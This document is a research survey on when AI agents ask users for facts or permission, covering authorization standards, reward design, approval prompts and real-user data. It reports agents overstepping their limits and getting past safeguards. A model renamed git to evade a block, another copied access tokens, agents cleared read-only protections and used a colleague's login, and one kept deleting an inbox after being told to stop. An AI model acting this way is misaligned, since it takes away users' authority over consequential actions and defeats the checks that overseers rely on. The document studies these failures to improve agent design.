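Training with a wider range of difficult users looks promising. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh et al., 2026) built a simulated user from real conversations and trained it to show 13 kinds of behavior, including hidden criteria, shifting goals and refusals to clarify. Agents trained with it averaged 29.5 points across eight UserRL-style environments, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. They also did better with all nine simulated users that neither group had trained with. The two training users differ in many ways, so the gain may not come from training on incomplete answers.

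*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) reports a similar result with people. A 31-billion-parameter agent learned by imitating successful conversations, including some with users who gave information slowly or pushed back. In 239 chats with 36 participants, its success rate was 36.4%, compared with 29.5% for an agent trained only on conversations with the standard simulated user. Participants reported unwanted actions in 10.2% of its chats, compared with 18.6% for the other agent. It made fewer tool calls but took more turns, averaging 15.2 per chat compared with 13.5.

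## How permission requests differ from information questions

"Which of your two bookings should I cancel?" asks for a fact. "May I cancel this booking?" asks for authority.

*BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a phone-operating agent that has separate actions for information questions and permission requests. The agent calls `clarify` when it cannot tell which of several things the user meant, then continues once the user answers. It calls `call_user` when the next step has a consequence that only the user is entitled to accept, such as a payment or a deletion. It then stops at the critical screen and hands over control, along with the information the user needs to decide.

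| | Information question | Permission request |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent lacks | A fact or preference | The user's authority |
| Whether a lookup can replace it | Often | Only if it finds permission the user has already given |
| Likely answer | Hard to predict | Usually yes, if the agent has understood the task |
| What the answer changes | Which result the agent produces | Whether the agent may produce that result |

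### Weighing the harm of an unwanted action

The earlier calculation of whether to guess or ask can include harm. Count a wanted action as worth 1. Let p be the probability that the user does not want the action, L the loss if the agent does it anyway, and q the burden of a question. Acting at once is worth (1 − p) − pL. Asking first is worth (1 − p) − q, because the agent then acts only if the user agrees. Asking is therefore better when

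pL > q.

The table uses illustrative numbers.

| Action | p | L | Expected loss, pL | q | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file that the user can restore with one command | 5% | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.02 | Act |
| Delete a database that has no backup | 1% | 50 | 0.5 | 0.02 | Ask |

The edit is five times as likely as the deletion to be unwanted, but the agent should ask only about the deletion. At these values, it should ask about an edit when p, the probability that the user doesn't want the action, exceeds 20%, and about a deletion when p exceeds 0.04%, or one in 2,500. An agent would struggle to estimate such a small probability accurately. Even a test on several hundred deletions could not show whether a probability it estimated at 0.01% was really 0.1%.

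Many actions fall between these extremes because the user can undo them for a limited time. Suppose the agent moves a folder to a trash bin that empties after 30 days. There is a 2% chance that the user wanted to keep the folder, in which case the loss is 0.1 if they restore it and 50 if it is deleted for good. If the user would notice in time in 90% of cases, the expected loss is 0.02 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 50) ≈ 0.10, so asking is better. If telling the user about the move raises that rate to 99%, the expected loss falls to about 0.012, and it is better to act and then tell the user than to ask.

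This calculation treats the user's approval only as evidence of what the user wants. If p were 0.01%, an agent following it would delete the database without asking. The user could reasonably object even if they had wanted the database gone, because the decision was theirs. But a rule that ignores the burden of asking can produce so many requests that people stop reading them, a danger that *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) traces to older research on alarms and automation.

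### Settled, resolved or disclosed

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, base their standard for when an agent may act on presuppositions, the claims a sentence takes for granted. For example, "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" presupposes that exactly one reservation fits the description. An agent may act only if each presupposition meets one of three conditions before the user loses the chance to object. The standard does not weigh a question against its burden.

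| Condition | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | What the agent has observed shows that the claim is true | A search that lists every match returns one reservation |
| Resolved | The agent presented the claim as open, and the user decided it or explicitly authorized the action as it stands | The user says which reservation to cancel |
| Disclosed | The agent told the user about the doubt while the action could still be undone | The agent makes a reversible cancellation and reports that a second reservation matches |

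Let σ be the set of situations that fit what the agent has observed, and let φ be the set of situations in which a claim is true. The claim is settled when σ ⊆ φ. If a search finds two matching reservations, no situation in σ has only one, so the observation refutes the claim that there is only one.

The standard has a precedent in agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. According to a 1958 summary of American law on the subject, someone who ought to notice that an instruction can be read in conflicting ways usually has no authority to act on it. An unanswered information question can therefore remove authority that the agent seemed to have. For example, an agent told to "cancel my booking" may have no authority to cancel anything if the user has two bookings rather than one.

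The experiments test whether agents check the facts their authority depends on, which is where permission requests and information questions overlap. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues did not test claims about authority itself, such as a claim that the person asking may cancel the reservation.

### Two matching records

One set of tasks has 16 templates, each an instruction to act on a named record. The agent has a search tool, a tool that opens a record, and one irreversible action, and its system prompt states only its role. The researchers varied whether one or two records fit the description and what the search revealed about the second one. They ran 36 earlier models and three of the newest available in October 2026, with 80 rollouts of each model in each condition. The table shows how often the models acted, in percent.

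| What the search returns | Earlier models | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only match | 80 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| One of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79 | 100 | 93 | 96 |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79 | 3 | 14 | 9 |
| One of two, with this limit stated in the tool's description | 84 | 38 | 81 | 68 |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
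| Both matches | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A count and a full list both contradict the claim that only one reservation fits, but the earlier models acted far more often after a count than after a list. Most could report the count correctly when asked separately. They acted in 8% of rollouts where they opened the second record and 74% of those where they did not. Because the models chose whether to open it, part of this difference may come from more cautious models opening it more often. The three newest models always opened the second record and never acted.

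The agents' caution depended on a sign that another record existed. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues prove that no agent can do better without such a sign. If every available lookup returns the same results whether one record matches or two, an agent can't distinguish the two cases, so it must act before asking at the same rate in both. A warning in the prompt can make it ask more often, but only by the same amount in each case.

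When the search gave a count, a one-sentence warning to act only within what the user's words authorize reduced acting from 54% to 9% among the earlier models. But only seven of the 36 became selective, still acting when one record matched but not when two did. Sixteen became reluctant to act even on a single listed match.

### Claims that the user makes

In 16 other templates, the user states a fact that the record may contradict. For example, the user says, "Delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty," but the record shows that it contains one item. Of the 31 earlier models tested, 27 acted reliably when the claim was true. These 27 acted in 95% of rollouts when the claim was true, 28% when a count showed it was false, and 29% when the search listed the item. Without the words "It is empty", they deleted a folder with one item in about two-thirds of rollouts, so the statement apparently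 gave them something to check.

In the reservation tasks, the user's statement "There is only one" had the opposite effect. When the search counted two matches, the 18 earlier models that acted reliably on a single match acted 65% of the time without this statement and 78% of the time with it. These models seem to have checked the user's claims about the record they could see but trusted claims about other records. The newest models didn't act on either kind of false claim.

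### Two customers with the same name

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested whether this matters in ordinary customer service by adding a second customer, with the same name and zip code as the person asking, to 87 of τ-bench's shop tasks. The benchmark's own lookup returns only the first match. The table shows the percentage of conversations with each result for 13 earlier models when the simulated user could give their street address.

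| Lookup | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one such customer exists | – | – | 66.0 |
| Returns the first match, who is the wrong customer | 25.8 | 92.0 | 11.8 |
| Returns every match | 4.2 | 30.1 | 54.9 |
| Returns every match with part of the street address hidden | 0.9 | 7.6 | 64.5 |
| Requires the street address when two customers match | 0 | 0 | 66.5 |

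When the address was partly hidden, agents still told the user the other customer's street name in about two-thirds of the relevant conversations, when asking which account was theirs. Requiring the street address avoided this because the tool gave the agent nothing to reveal. That result assumes the user knows the address and is truthful. No two customers in the original benchmark share a name and zip code, so these rates do not measure how often such mistakes happen in practice.

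Even the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, changed the wrong account in 18 of 80 conversations that used the original lookup, which gave no sign that a second customer existed.

### A vague "go ahead"

An agent can raise a doubt and still act without authority. In the same shop tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol changed the wrong account 14 times after questioning which account was right. In ten of these cases, the user's reply did not distinguish between the two accounts. In the other four, the user told the agent to continue with an account it had called verified.

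Under the standard, a user's "go ahead" counts as permission if the agent has said that two accounts match, that it cannot tell which is right, and which one it proposes to use. It does not count if the agent said "I have verified your account", because the user did not know that the agent was unsure which account was right.

A user can also approve an action without approving its consequences. In *Authorization Closure Graph*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a customer who pays for a $348 flight with a $500 nonrefundable certificate. The customer may approve the payment without realizing that the remaining $152 will be lost. Their software requires separate approval of that loss, and new approval if the amount changes.

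Requiring a decisive answer can also prevent agents from completing tasks. When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues told the two newest models not to accept a name and zip code if the lookup warned of other matches, the models stopped making changes to the wrong account. But the simulated user had no email address to give as further proof, and completed tasks fell from 67 of 80 to 2 of 80 even when only one customer matched.

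### Standing permission

A user can grant authority in advance, for example by telling an agent to book any suitable flight under $100. The standard describes no separate condition for this, but it can handle the case if "I have authority for this booking" is one of the claims the action depends on. That claim is true for a suitable $80 flight and false for a $120 one, so the agent can look up whether it has permission instead of asking the user.

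Wang and colleagues built software that records each permission a user gives and what it depends on. If a user booking for two passengers changes one passenger's travel date, the software withdraws its approval of that passenger's flight and keeps the other's. If a $120 fare exceeds the spending limit, the software asks the user to raise the limit for that booking. When an action would break a company rule that the user has no authority to waive, the software blocks it without asking.

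*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that automatic checkers better distinguished permitted actions from others when the request stated what the agent was allowed to do. It did not measure how often users would need to clarify those limits. Stating conditions may also help the acting agent. In AppWorld-UL, where the instruction specifies when to check with the user, GLM 5.1 passed 66.7% of confirmation tasks and 36.3% of underspecified ones. Qwen 3.7 Max had a similar gap.

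### Telling the user afterwards

Disclosure authorizes an action only while the user can still reverse it. In 63% of the rollouts where Qwen3.5-27B cancelled a reservation after seeing that there were two matches, its final message mentioned the other match, but the cancellation was permanent. The message was honest and may have helped the user rebook, but it came too late to authorize the cancellation.

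When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues gave 13 earlier models an undo tool that made the action reversible, some that had held back began to act. Twelve of the 13 acted after a count showed two matches, and 11 of these told the user about the other match in at most half of those rollouts. The standard also leaves open whether a message is enough if the user reads it a week later, when it may be too late to object in practice.

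### One answer that gives both

A single reply can supply both a fact and permission. In an example from *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages from agents to people, an agent has written a fix for a crash but does not know which of two configuration files is in use. It asks an engineer, who clicks a button labeled "Patch Production". The click both identifies the file and approves the change.

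If the button had read "The production file is active", Bob would have confirmed only that fact, and the agent would still have needed his approval to change a live system. Getting both answers with one button saves an interruption, as long as the message explains what the patch will do.

### Why task success does not teach permission

An outcome reward gives the agent a reason to ask what the user wants but little reason to ask permission, because when the user always agrees, getting approval doesn't change the final result. Mei Davis's return in τ-bench is an example.

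Suppose eight rollouts all cancel the right booking, and four of them ask permission first. All eight get a reward of 1, so their advantages are all zero and GRPO neither encourages nor discourages asking. If the developer also subtracts a penalty w for each question, w cancels out as before when GRPO normalizes the rewards. The four rollouts that asked have an advantage of −1 and the others +1, so training discourages asking permission.

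A simulated user who sometimes refuses makes asking useful, but GRPO can still train the agent not to ask. When the user wants to keep the booking, the four rollouts that ask earn 1 − w, where w is the penalty for asking, and the four that cancel without asking earn 0. The advantages are +1 for asking and −1 for not asking. Because GRPO rescales each group by its own standard deviation, preventing an unwanted cancellation counts no more than sparing the user an unnecessary question. If the agent makes no other mistakes, the user must refuse in more than half the tasks before training favors asking overall. Without the rescaling, the share of refusals only has to exceed w. With no penalty for asking, even rare refusals favor it.

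The simulated user must also refuse permission when the agent proposes the wrong action. With the lookup that returned every match, the earlier models changed the wrong account 67 times after questioning the simulated user. In 36 of those cases, the simulated user had confirmed the agent's choice. An agent trained with such a user would learn that asking permission rarely prevents a mistake.

Training environments usually lack real consequences as well. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, advises developers to train agents in copies of a system where every action can be undone, and to require human confirmation only for risky actions on the live system. This is sensible because an exploring agent might otherwise press a real delete button thousands of times. But the agent then practices without the approval step unless the developer simulates one.

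Results from finished agents show how much an outcome check can miss. On τ²-bench's airline tasks, Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded 72% of the time both with and without their permission software, so an outcome reward would have scored the two versions the same. But only 58.4% of the changes it made without the software met the policy and authorization requirements, compared with 94.7% with it. *PolicyGuide* (2026) reports that, in shop tasks that passed the final check, an ordinary agent made 47.6% of its changes without first doing a lookup that the company's policy required.

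Rewards for informative answers also undervalue permission. Li and colleagues, who trained a model to clarify questions about financial tables, score a reply by the logarithm of the factor by which it changes the probability of the correct answer. If an agent is already 99% sure that the user wants a cancellation, a similar measure would score a "yes" at only ln(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01.

### Penalizing unauthorized actions

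The developer can instead penalize acting without permission. If the penalty for cancelling without approval is 0.5, the four rollouts in which the agent asked receive a reward of 1 − w, and the others receive 0.5 even if the user would have agreed. Asking then earns a higher reward whenever w is below 0.5.

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, study this kind of reward for rules that do not affect task success, such as checking a precondition before acting or not repeating a request that someone has just refused. A program penalizes the specific action that breaks a rule and rewards the step that complies with it. They normalize these scores separately from the outcome reward so that neither obscures the other.

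A penalty alone doesn't work, because an agent can avoid every violation by doing nothing. When Li and Shi removed the outcome reward, task success fell to zero in every training run. They recommend keeping the outcome reward as the main incentive, penalizing identifiable actions rather than slow progress, and pairing each penalty with credit for compliance. They also start training with a few examples of compliant behavior, since an agent that never asks permission can't earn credit for it.

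On command-line tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with a penalty for destructive commands made 0.66 harmful actions per attempt, compared with 3.71 for one trained only on outcomes. The penalized model also issued about three times as many productive commands, so it had not simply become passive. Both models solved only around a tenth of the tasks, and the penalty did not cover missing approvals, so this is indirect evidence about permission requests.

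*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) uses a reward that weights correct escalation at +0.10 and the severity of blocked actions at −0.75. The reward also includes terms for task success and unnecessary access.

The BlueLM-GUI agent learned when to call the user from supervised examples, before reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning stage rewards progress and the share of steps that were necessary, so a permission request can lower the reward. For a task with five necessary subgoals, adding a tenth step to a nine-step rollout lowers the reward by about 0.03. A penalty for drifting from the supervised model helps preserve what the agent learned about when to call the user, and a separate safety system blocks actions involving money or private data during training.

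A penalty for unauthorized actions also needs a precise test of what counts as approval. If any earlier "yes" were enough, an agent could open every conversation by asking, "May I make whatever changes are needed?" and never ask again. Each approval should therefore cover only the action and consequences the agent described, as it does in Wang and colleagues' software.

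## Overreach, approval prompts and training agents to seek permission

Developers have reported cases in which their own agents went beyond what the user authorized. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) quotes three such accounts from 2026. Moonshot wrote that its model Kimi K3 sometimes makes unexpected decisions when a request is ambiguous, and suspected that training on long tasks was the cause. When a script blocked the version-control program git, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 got around the block by giving the program another name. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to another machine to restart a stalled job that the user had only asked it to keep alive.

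Anthropic and OpenAI found their cases by monitoring their own traffic. Outside researchers cannot see that traffic, so Lim and Neo built a test from public records of real coding work.

### Continuing real coding sessions

Lim and Neo took 100 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code from 41 projects, excluding sessions already known to contain misbehavior. A language model chose a natural point to cut each session. From there, DeepSeek V4 Flash simulated the user and the tools' output for up to three more exchanges, while the model under test acted as the agent. They tested three models in three situations, for a total of 900 runs.

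A judge model read each full session but scored only what the agent did after the cut. It answered one narrow question for each situation, such as whether the agent did anything to make a protected file writable. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the three models.

| Situation | What counted as overreach | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user only asks how or why questions | Doing anything beyond reading | 6% (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 31% (Kimi K3) |
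| The file that the agent must edit is read-only | Removing the protection or writing by another route | 87% | 94% (GPT-5.6 Terra) |
| The agent's login fails, and a colleague's is in a nearby file | Using the colleague's login | 1% | 6% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |

In one run, a user asked Kimi K3 why it had chosen a certain way of handling failures, and whether that would create duplicate tasks. Kimi K3 agreed with the criticism and edited three files. In another, DeepSeek V4 Pro submitted work from a colleague's account. When the user objected and asked whether it could withdraw the submission, it withdrew it, using the colleague's account again.

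The agent's authority was unclear in the read-only file runs, which makes their high rates less alarming than they look. The planned feature required changing the file, so an agent could reasonably take the error for a fault. Lim and Neo repeated these runs with a written project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. With the rule in place, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never broke through, while Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100 runs. In one run, Kimi K3 called the rule "a hard constraint" and then looked for a way around it.

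Most of the overreach was also mild. A second judge rated how far each agent exceeded its instructions, and how serious the consequences were, on a scale from 1 to 10. The three models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53.

The figures for questions are the least reliable. A person checked 30 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with every verdict about logins and read-only files that could be decided, but with only seven of ten about questions. Lim and Neo estimate that 55% of the judge's positive verdicts about questions were correct, which would put Kimi K3's rate closer to 17% than 31%. The login figures are probably too low, because in some runs the agent never came across the colleague's login.

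Agents that suspect a test may behave better than usual, but only five of the 900 runs contained a remark that might have expressed suspicion. When another judge compared transcripts with real sessions, it picked the continued sessions as more realistic 42% of the time, the original sessions 43%, and scenarios that a model had invented from scratch 29%. The rates still describe behavior in situations that Lim and Neo set up on purpose, not how often such situations arise.

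### What people do with approval prompts

Many coding tools ask the user to approve an action before it runs, which would catch some of this overreach if people read the prompts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so people may be less careful than they say.

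One interviewee paid close attention to the requests at first but found them so alike that "after that, I stopped caring". Another was too rushed to think about them. Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for prompts in Claude Code. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful user would also approve nearly every prompt if the agent nearly always asked to do something the user wanted.

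People also approve actions without being sure what will follow. One interviewee approved an action, and the agent did something they hadn't expected. Another gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it also changed others. Salerno and colleagues suggest that a prompt should say whether the user can undo the action and how. Most practitioners (76.6%) said they already check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully.

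A refusal can be just as unclear. One practitioner, debugging with OpenAI's Codex, refused several requests in a row. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. "No" might mean "don't use that command" or "don't attempt this at all", and Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let the user say which. A simulated user in training needs to make the same distinction, because otherwise a penalty for continuing after a refusal would also punish an agent that found an acceptable alternative.

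### Rules written in advance

Users could avoid repeated prompts by setting rules beforehand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this approach with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

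One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, a language model reviewed the actions first and passed only some to the user. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| Group | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when prompted |
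|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model reviews first | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Writes rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules had the least protection. After adjustment for differences between actions, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve each action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so few of the rules allowed or blocked an action outright. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, users approved 133 when asked.

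Part of the high approval rate may come from selection, since people who had chosen "never" did not see those prompts. But selection cannot explain the whole difference, because about 60% of all overreach in the rules group went ahead even when the total includes actions blocked by a "never" rule, compared with about 40% among people who approved each action. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed from the start. The experiment does not show why writing rules would make people more willing to approve.

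In the second group, the reviewing model referred all seven overreach actions to users, who approved nearly half of them.

An approval is not always a mistake, however, because Yan counts any action outside the assigned task as overreach, even if the user welcomes it. Everyone in the rules group who saw a prompt about phoning the airport to confirm the flight approved the call. Someone who understands such a request and agrees to it has authorized it. The approvals for permanently deleting an old work timesheet, given by 17 of 29 people, are more worrying, though nothing real was at stake.

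These results change the earlier calculation of when to ask permission. It assumed that the user always refuses an unwanted action. If the user instead approves an unwanted action with probability a, asking prevents only part of the harm, and it is better than acting when

(1 − a) · pL > q,

where p is the chance that the action is unwanted, L the loss if it is, and q the burden of the question. With a = 0.4, the value of asking before deleting the database falls from 0.5 to 0.3, still far above a burden of 0.02. But each needless prompt may also make the user less attentive to the next one, which raises a. That harm is missing from q, so a developer who looks only at the burden of single questions will allow too many.

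### Training agents to seek permission

Ai, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *InquireMobile*, trained a 3-billion-parameter phone agent to call the user before steps such as payments, logins and deletions, and when a request was unclear. They collected 975 screens on which an agent should call the user and 3,000 on which it should not. The agent first imitated annotated answers and then trained with GRPO. Each step earned the reward

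R = R_F + R_T + R_A.

R_F is 1 for correctly formatted output and −1 otherwise. R_T is 1 if the agent chose the same type of action as the annotator. R_A scores the details of the action, such as whether a tap landed on the right button or how closely a question's wording matched the annotator's.

If the annotator called the user before a payment, an agent that does the same in the same words earns a reward of 3, and one that taps "Pay" earns 1. On an ordinary screen where the annotator tapped a button, the correct tap earns 3 and a needless call to the user earns 1. The reward discourages both mistakes, but it penalizes an unauthorized payment no more than an unnecessary question. It also doesn't depend on the user's reply, so the agent gets no practice in handling a refusal.

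Ai and colleagues tested each stage on 190 instructions.

| Training | Called the user at the right time | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Imitation only | 27.9% | 2.2% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Both | 52.6% | 7.9% |

Reinforcement learning alone hardly taught the agent to call the user, even though the reward directly credited doing so. As in earlier experiments, GRPO needed an imitation stage to supply examples it could reinforce. The final agent still failed to call the user on nearly half the occasions when it should have, and it failed at almost everything else. The experiment therefore shows that training can instill the habit, but not that the resulting agent is useful.

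The 52.6% is also weak evidence about permission in particular, because only 52 of the 975 screens were in the category for risky steps such as payments and deletions, while 571 concerned unclear intentions.

When Ai and colleagues read through the runs, they also found that the agent trained only by imitation often asked for confirmation when the user wanted it to proceed. They report that reinforcement learning reduced these requests, but they give no rate, and they had designed every test instruction to need a question. About 200 members of the public rated the final agent 2.25 out of 5 on average and the imitation-only agent 1.45.

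*Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses needless permission requests more directly. Its reward depends on the type of user request. When the request is harmless and the tool is suitable, the agent should call the tool without checking, even if the tool is sensitive. When an ambiguous request involves a sensitive tool, the agent should ask, and act only if the user confirms. This rewards the agent for telling the two cases apart, provided the training requests are labeled correctly.

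The phone agent in *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* performs far better than InquireMobile. It learned by imitation when to call the user. During reinforcement learning, a judge model also scores each step +1 if it is necessary, 0 if it is useless and −1 if it is harmful. A well-timed permission request can therefore earn credit of its own, if the judge recognizes that it was necessary.

The phone maker vivo, which developed BlueLM-GUI, also built a benchmark of 150 tasks, close to 40% of which require the agent to involve the user. An agent fails if it goes past a decision about money or private data without handing control to the user, even if it appears to finish the task. BlueLM-GUI scored 87.4% on this benchmark and 84.9% on AndroidWorld, an ordinary test of phone tasks. Other agents' results suggest that skill at operating a phone does not ensure that an agent will consult the user. Qwen3.8-Max,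 a much larger model, scored 85.3% on AndroidWorld but only 64.2% on vivo's benchmark, and a small agent called PhoneBuddy scored 83.2% and 39.0%.

Vivo trained its agent for the behavior its own benchmark measures, so some of this lead is unsurprising. The benchmark also gives only a single overall score, so readers can't tell how many failures came from failing to ask and how many from asking unnecessarily.

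### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which introduced a new version on 29 October 2026, says that models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions as well as their instructions. It also says that models should use judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation and stay faithful to human intent and oversight.

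The Spec also ranks sources of authority. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both sets of limits. A user's approval therefore cannot authorize something the developer has ruled out. The new version adds guidance on using earlier conversations and memories as evidence of what a person wants, which could let an agent ask fewer questions.

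OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, published in March, says more specifically that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their real-world effects. An agent following this would choose a sensible file name without asking but would be much more careful about deleting a file. The choice is harder when a read-only file blocks a feature the user requested, because unlocking the file could count as either filling in a missing detail or causing a side effect.

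Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new Model Spec similar in substance to the old one. He criticized many of its new examples because several considerations already settle their answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. That would be a weakness in training data for permission requests, because most of the errors in Lim and Neo's tests happened where the limits were unclear.

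### A learned habit and an enforced check

An agent told to ask for permission may still act without it. Yan describes a safety researcher who instructed an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. Software outside the model can block an action even when the model attempts it.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system whose developers label each type of action in advance. The system always asks the user to approve actions that cannot be reversed, such as uploading a file, and never asks about harmless ones, such as scrolling. Some actions, such as clicking a button, could be either, so a language model decides whether they need approval.

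The two approaches fail in different places.

| Situation | Agent trained to ask | Software that requires approval |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks a question and the agent starts editing | Can recognize that nobody requested a change | Lets it through if the user has allowed edits in general |
| The agent finds a colleague's login | Can recognize whose account it is | May see only a routine command to switch accounts |
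| The agent decides that a rule doesn't matter | Goes ahead | Still blocks the action |
| A long task contains many harmless edits | Can ask once about the risky one | May ask about all of them |

Software can also put actions in the wrong category. Yan tested a language model that assigned tools to categories from their names and descriptions. Under a "never" rule, the system would have failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule covered and would have stopped 4% of the tools it didn't cover. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the share of covered tools it missed to 11%, but raised the share of other tools it stopped to 7%. In the experiment with people, five of the 18 actions belonged to none of the four categories and ran automatically.

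An enforced limit also has to be one the agent cannot remove. A read-only setting helps enforce a limit, but the agents in Lim and Neo's tests could change it. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly identified one such setting as a deliberate protection, then cleared it and continued. One Kimi K3 run tried six ways around the block.

Using both approaches helps less if the user approves too readily. Suppose the agent fails to ask before 10% of unauthorized actions, the software misses 14%, and these errors are independent. Only 1.4% would then run without the user being asked. But if the user approves 40% of the rest, about 41% of all unauthorized actions would run, compared with 48% with the software alone. Using only the software but halving the approval rate to 20% would lower the total to 31%. These numbers are illustrative, and two language models may well miss the same cases, which would make the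 second check even less useful.

The best reason to train the agent as well is therefore to make the prompts fewer and clearer. Software can report that a command will delete a folder, and the agent can add that two folders matched the description and that it is unsure which one the user meant. If the software accepts the user's answer as approval for that exact action, the user doesn't have to approve it twice.

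Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that people should check on an agent just before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, when the agent is very uncertain, and when an action affects someone other than the user. They examined 63 papers, manuals and other public documents about agents. Forty clearly described how the agent's access to tools worked, but only six showed where the checkpoints were, and two explained how to recover from a mistake. Undisclosed systems may do better, but a buyer usually couldn't learn about checkpoints or recovery from such documents.

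*BlueLM-GUI* uses both approaches, since the safety system from its training stays in place after release. *What Broke & Why* recommends audit logs and limits on what the agent can reach and how fast it can act, as well as human confirmation. If forbidden payments are blocked during training and attempting one only wastes a step, the agent could still learn to rely on the block, so the reward should penalize the attempt itself.

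## What is known from real users

Researchers trained most of the agents described so far with simulated users, and mostly tested them that way too. Evidence from real users bears on three different claims: that people prefer fewer questions, that they get better results when an assistant asks questions, and that an agent trained with simulated users behaves well with real ones. Evidence for one claim may not support another, because an assistant's questions can please people without improving their results.

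### How often coding agents stop to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and both happened more often on complex tasks. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for a large sample of stops and interruptions. The table gives the most common ones.

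| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To get test results or other facts for diagnosing a problem | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
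| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Most training environments imitate vague or incomplete requests, which account for only 13% of these stops. Claude most often asked users to choose between approaches, which they often can't do in advance because they haven't seen the options. But these shares cover only the questions Claude chose to ask, so they don't measure which questions it should have asked. Some of the interruptions in which users supplied missing context were probably cases where Claude should have asked, though the same category includes corrections of ordinary mistakes.

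As users gained experience with Claude Code, they interrupted it more often but also more often let it act without approval. People with about 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. The share of sessions in which users let every action run without approval rose from about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for problems instead of approving each step. They may also take on harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions anyway.

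*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code. Agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. Users interrupted them in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7% by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Most corrections therefore came after the agent had stopped, and Anthropic's comparison of questions with interruptions leaves out these later corrections.

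*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied developers' pushback against coding agents in 20,574 sessions and found that misreading the developer's intent was one of seven recurring problems. A language model labeled the pushback, and the sessions came from developers who publish their logs, who may not be typical. The study doesn't show how many corrections a question from the agent would have prevented.

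### People working with assistants that ask

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared three assistants in a controlled study with 201 people, who each used one of them to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. One assistant was an 8-billion-parameter model trained on conversations with a simulated user. Training scored each reply by simulating how the conversation might continue, then rating the result for task success, brevity and engagement. The other two assistants were the original model with and without a prompt encouraging questions. None of the assistants used tools.

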